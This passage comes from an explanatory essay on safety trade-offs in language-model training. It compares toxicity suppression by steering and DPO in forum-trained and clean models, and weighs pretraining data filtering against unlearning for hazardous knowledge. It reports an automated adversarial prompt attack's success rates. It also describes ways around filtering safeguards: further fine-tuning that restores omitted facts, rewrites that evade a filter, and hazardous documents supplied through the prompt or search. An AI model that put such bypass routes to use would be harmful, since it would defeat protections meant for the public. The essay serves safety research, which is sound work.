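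The model trained with forum text started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under both methods. The DPO result is the most convincing, since the forum-trained model was less than half as toxic as the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts, at almost the same loss. The steering result looks less impressive when the models are compared at settings that raise loss by similar amounts. Medium steering of the forum-trained model raised loss about as much as strong steering of the clean model. At those settings, the clean model was slightly less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts but much more toxic on ToxiGen.

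Strong steering also raised the loss by 0.61 in the forum-trained model but by only 0.28 in the clean one. If toxicity were less entangled in the forum-trained model, its loss should have risen less, unless the same steering setting shifts that model more. The evidence for the practical benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

An attack with automatically generated prompts succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests with the strongly steered forum-trained model and 46% with the clean one. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Li and colleagues chose the 10% share after looking at the results, and toxicity after steering rose again at higher shares. They trained each version only twice, and 10% may not be right for a model hundreds of times larger. A version trained on the same amount of polite forum text would have helped show whether the toxicity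 or just the informal language mattered.

Steering and DPO suppress toxicity without removing it. Training on forum data made suppression work better but also left more toxicity to suppress. Without steering or DPO, the forum-trained model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, about 50% higher than the clean model.

### Hazardous knowledge

The case for omission is different when the target is technical knowledge and the developer intends to release the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims in its subtitle that filtering pretraining data "builds tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models. Tampering includes the kind of further training that restored most of the pretrained facts in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

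A filtered model is likely to resist attempts to teach it the omitted material, because it has to learn each fact from a text that contains it, and an attacker must first obtain those texts. The fair test is to give a filtered model and an unlearned one the same kind of further training and compare how much each needs to reach a given score. With enough training, the filtered model can still reach that score, since a model that can learn biology from one collection of papers can learn it from another.

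The filter also has to catch the knowledge in every form it takes. *Deep Ignorance* includes instructions for a language model to rewrite a dense scientific document as a graduate lecture or a multiple-choice exam. These versions would keep technical content from the original without looking much like a research paper. A filter that recognized only papers would miss them, but a broader one would discard more harmless science.

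Even a perfect filter on the training data controls only what the weights contain. If a user pastes a hazardous document into the prompt, or connects the model to a search engine that finds one, a model that reads well in general may be able to explain it and answer questions about it. Filtering therefore protects best against someone who has the weights but not the documents.

### When a model needs to know

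Omission is the better choice when the developer can identify the relevant documents, can do without their other content, and will lose control of the model after release. It can't satisfy a request that arrives after training, such as a person asking for their data to be deleted, unless the developer retrains the model. It is also impractical for gender, so researchers swapped words instead.

Knowledge of toxic language is useful for moderation and self-debiasing in a model that users can reach only through a hosted service. But a developer could filter toxic documents out of the generating model's training text and use them to train a separate classifier that checks its output. This would avoid much of the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found.

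The knowledge needed to recognize harmful content is easier to separate from the knowledge needed to produce it for hazardous topics than for toxicity. Recognizing an insult takes most of the knowledge needed to write one, but a model can recognize and refuse a question about making a nerve agent without knowing any of the steps.
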